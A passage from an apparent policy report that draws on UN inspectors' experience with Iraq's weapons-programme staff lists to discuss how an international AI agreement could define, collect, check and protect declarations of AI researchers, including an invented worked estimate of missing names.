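The compendium gives a more practical reason to study a weapons programme's staff than any Blix had offered the Council. Iraq had money, imported equipment and well-educated chemists, but UNMOVIC concluded that the country lacked engineers who knew how to run a chemical plant. Iraq repeatedly put a small group of very able scientists in charge of unskilled and inexperienced workers. The missile programme had the same weakness. After 15 years and heavy spending, Iraq still could not make its own gyroscopes.

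A list of names and degrees would not have shown what Iraq's weapons specialists could build. According to UNMOVIC, about 80% of the chemical programme's specialists with doctorates had studied or trained abroad, yet the programme's nerve agents were of low purity. In the biological field, UNMOVIC suggests that Taha's team may have succeeded where the earlier Al-Hazen Institute had failed because the team's members had practical experience. To estimate what a group could build, an inspector would need to know what its members had already made, at what scale and how well it had worked.

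UNMOVIC also found that junior people made useful witnesses. Its *Iraq's Procurement Activities* lists, among effective methods, interviews with everyone from senior managers to the drivers who had carried the goods. Blix's pyramid would have left out most drivers. His limit was reasonable for a first list, since inspectors who are short of interpreters cannot interview every driver. But a list could meet his request in full and still omit some of the people best placed to say where a shipment had gone.

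Inspectors could easily spoil even a good witness's evidence. UNMOVIC admits that its inspectors and UNSCOM's often asked vague questions, hoping for a lead, and that this did not work. When people who had sat through the same interview compared notes, they had understood it very differently. Some of the audio recordings were unintelligible. For missiles, UNMOVIC found documents more reliable than interviews, because memory and point of view affected what people said.

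Iraq could also hide, destroy or forge documents, and UNMOVIC got its best results by combining methods. Its investigation of VX used import records, information from suppliers, Iraqi documents, defectors and chemical samples. Interviews with scientists and technicians helped identify gaps in Iraq's declaration, and the samples then showed that VX had been on equipment where Iraq had not admitted it.

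The compendium criticises what the inspectors asked Iraq to declare. They tended to collect everything in case it proved useful, and few of them mastered the resulting volumes. Loose phrases such as "capable of being modified" confused Iraqi officials and divided the inspectors. UNMOVIC recommended shorter declarations that concentrate on key points and define what to include. This recommendation was about equipment, but resolution 1441's demand for "all personnel" associated with the programmes was also loosely worded, and Iraq and the inspectors were still arguing about whom it covered when the war began.

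According to UNMOVIC, Iraq knew that foreign companies had given the inspectors information, but it did not know which companies or how much. In many cases it therefore declared suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. The same uncertainty might have led Iraq to list people the inspectors did not know about, since UNMOVIC had given Iraq its total for Muthanna without the names behind it, but UNMOVIC had almost no time left to test the idea.

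## What the Iraqi lists teach about declaring AI staff

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to stop or limit the development of the most advanced AI. Most would check compliance mainly by monitoring the specialised chips used to train AI systems. They also treat people who work on AI as a source of evidence, much as Blix treated Iraq's weapons engineers, but they include less detail on how inspectors would identify those people.

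### What the AI proposals say about people

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. By their count, five would protect whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor researchers' employment. The comparison has no category for lists of staff.

One of the eight is a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a halt to work on AI that would far surpass human abilities. Each state would have 120 days to register its clusters of AI chips, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

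The draft treaty contains no similar register of people. Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers working close to the banned areas. The United States and China could interview these researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the treaty's technical body could monitor the researchers' employment. Each agency would need the researchers' names, but the draft does not explicitly oblige it to hand over a list.

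A later paper by one of the drafters, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), comes closer to a staff declaration. Scher expects that high-risk organisations and individuals would have to declare themselves to inspectors and accept monitoring. This would help with law-abiding companies, but someone planning banned research in secret would be unlikely to come forward.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify an agreement, three of which depend mainly on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. For the interviews, developers would regularly send relevant employees to meet inspectors in private. A developer might lie about who its relevant employees are, so inspectors could check publications and social media, test whether people know what their jobs require, and check whether the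 group is about the usual size. Members of the group could also report a developer that sent impostors or left people out.

No international agreement appears to require states to name their AI staff. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not yet exist. The nearest precedent they and others cite is the right to speak to people. Scher points out, for example, that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility.

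### Deciding who counts

In December 2002 Iraq could dispute whom its list should cover because the Security Council, Blix and his spokesman had each described it differently.

A request for "AI staff" would leave even more room for argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million. A list of 5,000 names could therefore be complete under one definition and omit more than 99% of the people covered by another.

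Companies' own credits do not establish which staff should be declared. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, 85 of them "core", and 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini, 712 of them core. The companies did not use these labels consistently, and OpenAI's total left out the Microsoft staff who supported the computing infrastructure.

A better request would describe what people did and when. For example, it could cover everyone who had permission between two dates to change the training code for a model above a stated size, along with their supervisors. Inspectors could then use access records to decide whether a particular engineer belonged on the list.

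The dates matter because a developer could otherwise understate how long a project lasted, as Iraq did with its VX programme. An AI company could date a project from its first large training run and omit the people who did the earlier research.

How far down the hierarchy a list should go depends on what the inspectors want to know. A researcher may be the best witness to a banned training method, but Baker and colleagues note that builders, maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers and purchasing staff might know about a hidden data centre. UNMOVIC similarly found drivers useful. Listing all these workers would be impractical, so a treaty could require a standing list of researchers and let inspectors ask for the names of other staff when they had questions about a particular site.

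### Checking a list against independent names

Inspectors need names from other sources to check whether a list is complete, and they should collect those names before the list arrives. Published papers are an obvious place to start. Scher and colleagues added up 2,708 credited contributors from the publications of six AI developers, but found too little information to count those at Anthropic and xAI.

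Checking a state's list against published names would mainly catch careless omissions, since a state that wanted to cheat could read the same papers and list everyone named in them. To catch deliberate omissions, inspectors need names that the state does not know they have, perhaps from suppliers or former employees. They should also let witnesses volunteer names before showing them any, which UNSCOM failed to do with Hussein Kamel.

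The following example uses invented numbers. A state declares 2,000 AI staff. Inspectors independently know of 500 people who should be on the list and find 350 of them there. The list therefore covers 70% of the known group. If it covers everyone else equally well, then 2,000 is 70% of the total:

Estimated total = 2,000 × 500 ÷ 350 ≈ 2,857

This would mean the list is missing about 857 people, including the 150 the inspectors already know about and roughly 707 they do not. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and later checking what share of a new catch is marked.

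The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- Both sets of names use the same definition of AI staff and contain nobody who falls outside it.
- Nobody joins or leaves between the dates of the two lists.
- The inspectors match the names correctly. If they mistake two spellings of one name for two people, they will find too few matches and overestimate the total.
- People the inspectors know about are neither more nor less likely than others to be on the state's list.

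If all these assumptions held, the estimate would usually be within about 150 of the true total. The last one will often fail even if the state is honest, because well-known researchers are more likely to appear in both sets of names. The inspectors would then find too many matches and underestimate the total.

Deliberate omission breaks the same assumption more seriously, because the state chooses who is missing. The table shows how the invented example could change.

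| Invented case | Names declared | People inspectors know | People in both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The omissions are random | 2,000 | 500 | 350 | 2,857 | 2,857 |
| The state learns the inspectors' names and adds the missing 150 | 2,150 | 500 | 500 | 2,150 | 2,857 |
| A secret team of 400 more people is in neither set | 2,000 | 500 | 350 | 2,857 | 3,257 |
| 100 of the missing people were outside the definition | 2,000 | 400 | 350 | 2,286 | 2,286 |

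In the second case the list appears complete but omits 707 people. This is a good reason to keep the inspectors' names secret, as UNMOVIC did when it gave Iraq only its total for Muthanna. In the third case the estimate leaves out the 400 people on the secret team, because they could not have appeared in either set of names. An estimate close to the declared total therefore would not rule out a secret project.

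The estimate depends heavily on the definition. In the last case, removing 100 people who never belonged in the comparison reduces the estimated number of omissions from 857 to 286.

Inspectors would learn more by sorting the missing people by role. Suppose their 500 names were 300 researchers and 200 data-centre engineers, and the state had listed 290 of the researchers but only 60 of the engineers. Overall coverage would still be 70%, but it would be 97% for researchers and 30% for engineers. Inspectors could then investigate whether the state had misunderstood the request or was hiding data centres. Outsiders could not make this comparison for Iraq because Blix published only totals.

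### Asking where people have worked

UNMOVIC asked Iraq for employment records only twelve days before its inspectors left. An AI agreement could require such records from the start, which would give inspectors time to look into unfamiliar employers and check the records with the people concerned.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors monitor researchers' "employment status", which, read narrowly, could mean only whether someone has a job. To conclude that Iraq's centrifuge team had largely broken up, the IAEA needed to know who had worked together and where they had gone since. If 20 people who had trained large AI models left several companies in the same month and joined an unknown employer, inspectors would have good reason to ask what that employer did. They could get an early hint from financial intelligence, which Scher suggests states could use to detect hiring.

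Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. It offered scientists jobs and contact with foreign colleagues, which gave them a reason to make themselves known. A treaty that put AI researchers out of work could offer them the same. In Iraq, people had much stronger reasons to stay off the lists.

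Still, an employment record shows who employed someone but little about what they did there. Iraq's chemists usually had to change workplaces to move from nerve agents to pesticides, whereas an AI researcher could switch from permitted to banned research without leaving their desk. Computing work is easier to check because inspectors can repeat a computation, but not a researcher's year at work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results.

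### Asking about omissions before drawing conclusions

The names missing from Iraq's chemical and biological lists did not point to active secret programmes, so inspectors should first ask why a name is missing. The person may have left the country, changed their name or done a job that the definition did not cover.

The draft treaty has a procedure that would suit such questions. One state raises a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. A few missing names would be easy to explain in that time, but a company might need longer to check hundreds.

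Asking also has a drawback, because it tells the state which names the inspectors hold. In the invented example, the inspectors could ask about 50 of the 150 missing people and withhold the other 100 names. If the state then added only those 50 to its list, it probably fixed just what it was asked about. If it also added most of the other 100, it probably searched its records properly.

The penalties need the same care. In 2003 the dispute over Iraq's list became part of an argument for war. The draft treaty would allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack AI hardware if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence. Missing names should not count as such evidence on their own. But if omissions had no consequences, states would have little reason to prepare a careful list. A reasonable compromise would be to penalise states that refuse to answer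 specific questions or whose answers prove false.

### Keeping the names from intelligence services

In 1991, inspectors relayed Iraqi documents to Washington, and UNSCOM's later contacts with intelligence services gave scientists more reason to keep quiet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a similar problem by design. Its technical body, which "does not filter or withhold information", would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Both governments would presumably get any staff list or interview notes it held, and their intelligence services would do much of the verification.

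Under another article, reports about researchers should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The draft does not explain how to reconcile this with unfiltered sharing. A government could receive a report without names and then get the names from the underlying file.

The drafters have a good reason for the sharing rule, since neither power would trust a technical body that could hide evidence from it. Intelligence also helps inspectors, as when UNSCOM needed aerial pictures to disprove Iraq's story about its missile launchers. A treaty could let intelligence services give leads to the inspectors but forbid the inspectors to pass names back. The drawback, as David Kay argued about Iraq, is that the services may give worse leads if they never learn what the inspectors found.

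Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. States might find these interviewers easier to trust than another power's officials, and a government could set up the office faster than states could create a new international body. The office would still need firm rules about who could read the interview notes.

A cryptographic method called private set intersection could also limit what each side reveals. It lets two parties count the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In the invented example, inspectors could learn that 350 names matched without telling the state which 150 people it had left out. Both sides would need a consistent way to identify people, because the method would treat different spellings as different names. The inspectors would also have to stop the state from adding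 guesses to its list to find out whom they knew about.

### Protecting the people named

Iraqi officials knew whom UNMOVIC had asked to see, so anyone who went alone could become a suspect. Baker and colleagues sensibly propose that the developer send all the relevant employees to the inspectors' office from time to time, for visits of equal length, so that it could not tell from the visits who had reported something. This would work less well for companies such as Amazon's cloud business or the chip maker TSMC, which each employ around 100,000 people and could send only a selection.

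The draft treaty and Scher would let a researcher's home state oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. The state's observer could stop a foreign inspector from demanding trade secrets, but could also intimidate the witness, as Iraq's minders did. A list of agreed questions would protect secrets with less risk to the witness. Baker and colleagues would also let developers learn from their employees whether inspectors had pressed them for secrets, though an employer could use that conversation to find out what else the employees had said.

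The draft treaty would require states to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, their families and their close associates, and to offer them asylum. But this protection would apply only if the whistleblower had reported a violation or another serious danger. A researcher who appeared on a list and had nothing to report would not qualify, even if the list had exposed them to threats.

Threats also occur outside dictatorships and state weapons programmes. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that four of 30 whistleblowers had received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the figure does not show how often ordinary whistleblowers receive threats, let alone people who are only named on a staff list.

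Money could encourage people to come forward, and the US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. But rewards can produce false reports, as Amir al-Saadi warned when Washington offered to resettle Iraqi scientists. Baker and colleagues would limit this by paying only for allegations that inspectors could confirm independently. This rule could not have stopped Curveball, who wanted asylum, from inventing his story, but it would discourage people from inventing similar ones for money.

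### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and the Security Council could demand things of it that nobody could impose on the United States or China. Parties to an AI treaty would have to accept the same demands they made of others, so they would probably ask for fewer names, because each would consider what its rivals could do with the names of its own researchers.

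Iraq's lists also mostly covered former staff of state programmes. Many AI developers are private companies whose employees do lawful work and change jobs often. Lists of these employees could be out of date within weeks, but they should be easier to compile than Iraq's were, because a company knows who works for it. Iraq had to trace people who had left military factories more than ten years earlier.

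The closest Iraqi parallel is the list of current missile staff. Iraq considered their work legal, but UNMOVIC ruled that one of the missiles was forbidden. AI researchers could face a similar change, since the draft treaty would let its technical body revise the definitions of restricted work. People who had declared a lawful job could later be listed as having experience of banned research. A treaty should therefore say that nobody can be punished for work that was legal when they did it.

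Weapons programmes like Iraq's needed large workforces, but future AI projects may not. Scher expects AI systems to take over a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research. Baker and colleagues think people could still lead the organisations and build and maintain the data centres. If so, a list limited to researchers would miss the most useful witnesses.

Secret AI research may also need little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two major models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Inspectors would struggle to find so few chips, so witnesses would matter more. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so there would be fewer witnesses.

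The advice to define the list carefully, collect independent names and ask about omissions applies equally to AI, because it holds for any declaration by someone who knows more than the inspectors. Protecting the people named is at least as important, since current AI researchers have skills that rival governments want. Employment histories would be less informative than in Iraq because AI researchers can change what they do without changing jobs. Keeping names from intelligence services would be harder because the governments that run those services would also run the treaty.

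### The case against making a list

A government could reasonably decide that a list of AI staff would be too dangerous to make. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. A hostile service with their names and workplaces would know whom to recruit, threaten or kill. It could already find many of them in published papers, but a treaty list would add people who had deliberately stayed out of public view.

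People might also need protection from their own government. Scher warns that officials could use some verification measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would carry a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. A treaty list would make it easier for a government to enforce an order like Saddam Hussein's ban on key scientists leaving Iraq, and the government could say it kept the list to meet its international obligations.

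A list of AI staff might bring little benefit, because a state running a secret project would leave its staff off the list. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, he thinks automated checks, such as AI review of a company's code, would be best. None of these methods requires a central list of names. Scher and colleagues also suggest that monitoring chip manufacturers could be cheaper than monitoring their employees.

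These are strong arguments against a large international register, but inspectors who want to interview staff still need to know whom to invite. If the employer chooses, it can send only people it trusts. If the inspectors compile their own list without treaty rules, as UNSCOM largely did, the people on it may have even less protection.

A more limited option would have each company keep a list of staff by role and date at its own offices. Inspectors could read it there, choose people to interview at random and take away only the totals. Baker and colleagues describe a similar practice at the IAEA, whose inspectors check the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. Nobody could steal the names of a whole country's AI researchers from one file. But inspectors could not easily compare lists from different companies, so they might miss a group of researchers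 who had left several employers to work together in secret.
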